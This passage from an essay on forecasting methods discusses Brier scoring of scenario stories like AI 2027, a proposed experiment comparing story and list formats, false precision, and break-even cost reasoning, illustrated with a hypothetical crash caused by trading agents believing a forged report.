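The first part is unavoidable, and the second is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe.

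A single outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the market crashes in 2027, the reader who jumped to 20% will outscore the one who moved to 7%, even if 7% was the better forecast. The better forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 60 independent questions of this kind. Distinguishing 6% from 7% by the same standard would take more than 10,000 questions. Scores can therefore be used to identify readers who overreact badly to scenarios, but not those who are slightly off.

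Brier scores don't suit whole stories. If every detail has to come true, almost every story is false, so an author who gave the exact sequence a 1% chance would almost always score a near-perfect 0.0001 without showing any skill. If a close match is enough, somebody has to decide afterwards what counts as close. AI 2027's grades depended on such choices and measured progress relative to the story's pace, which isn't a probability.

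A scenario's author should publish a set of questions with it and give each one a probability and a fixed weight in the final score. Some questions should be about events that would count against the scenario if they happened. Readers can write down their own estimates for the same questions before and after reading, and later score both sets to see whether the scenario made them more accurate.

The later steps of a story usually can't be scored, because a conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition comes true. In the trading example, the 30% figure for the last step can be checked only if agents have already driven the index down 7% in a day, which by the reader's own numbers happens about once in 30 years. Readers therefore have to judge that figure by the argument for it.

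### A test with three groups

Comparing people who read a story with people who read a plain list can show which group is closer to the truth only if both groups forecast events that will be settled within, say, a year.

Researchers could ask several hundred forecasters for probabilities, then have some read the scenario, others a plain list of its claims and arguments, and the rest an unrelated text of the same length. All of them would give probabilities again that day and two weeks later. Comparing the list's readers with those who read the unrelated text would measure the effect of the content, and comparing the scenario's readers with the list's readers would measure the effect of the story form. If the scenario's readers change their probabilities more than the list's readers do, a worsening in their Brier scores would mean that the story misled them, while an improvement would mean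 that the list's readers had changed their minds too little.

One scenario wouldn't be enough, however many people read it, because all their forecasts would be scored against the same outcomes. If AI progress sped up that year, any story about fast progress would look helpful. A better test would use about 30 scenarios on different subjects, including some that predict less change than most forecasters expect, and ask four questions about each. Each forecaster could read two scenarios as stories and two as lists, and answer the questions for two more without reading either version. With 600 forecasters, each version of each scenario would have about 40 readers. Answers to questions about the same scenario tend to go the same way, so the 120 questions would give less information than 120 independent ones, but they should still be enough to reveal large errors. Language models could turn each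 list into a story, and an editor could then remove any added facts so that both versions had the same content.

Participants should also be free to stop reading. The researchers would record who stopped but still include them in the results, because a list can't improve forecasts if nobody finishes it.

### False precision, unread lists and rare disasters

A figure such as 1% for the trading crash looks more exact than it is, because it is the product of three guesses. Lempert and colleagues warn of "misplaced concreteness", the habit of treating any probability distribution as a true measure of what will happen. The remedy is to state how wrong the guesses could be. If each of the three could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the probability of the new path is between about 0.1% and 8%. That range is very wide, but it still excludes the 15% a reader would need to justify a total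 of 20%. Leaving the number out wouldn't make readers more careful, as Wigley and Raper's 35 equally likely scenarios showed.

Few people read plain lists, so replacing scenarios with lists would be a mistake. An author can instead use each step and its probability as a chapter heading, such as "Agents at several firms believe a forged report (1 in 3)". Readers would then see each probability just before the part of the story that might make them forget it. This format is untested, and the headings may spoil the story for some readers.

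Disaster planners have the best reason to ignore probabilities. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett 2009) traces scenario planning to Herman Kahn, who showed the US Air Force alternative paths to nuclear war in the 1950s. A planner can learn from such a story that two emergency systems rely on the same power line, whether the war has a 1% or a 10% chance of happening. Similarly, a bank might learn from an AI scenario that its backup system uses the same model as its main one.

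Probability matters again once the remedy costs money, but a rough one may be enough:

break-even probability = cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

Suppose a rule forcing trading agents to confirm alarming news would cost firms $50 million a year, and would prevent a $10 billion loss if the forged announcement ever came. The rule pays for itself if the chance of that loss is above 0.5% a year. A supervisor who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 8% can both support the rule without resolving their disagreement. A supervisor who puts it at 0.1% should oppose the rule, unless it also prevents smaller, more frequent losses.
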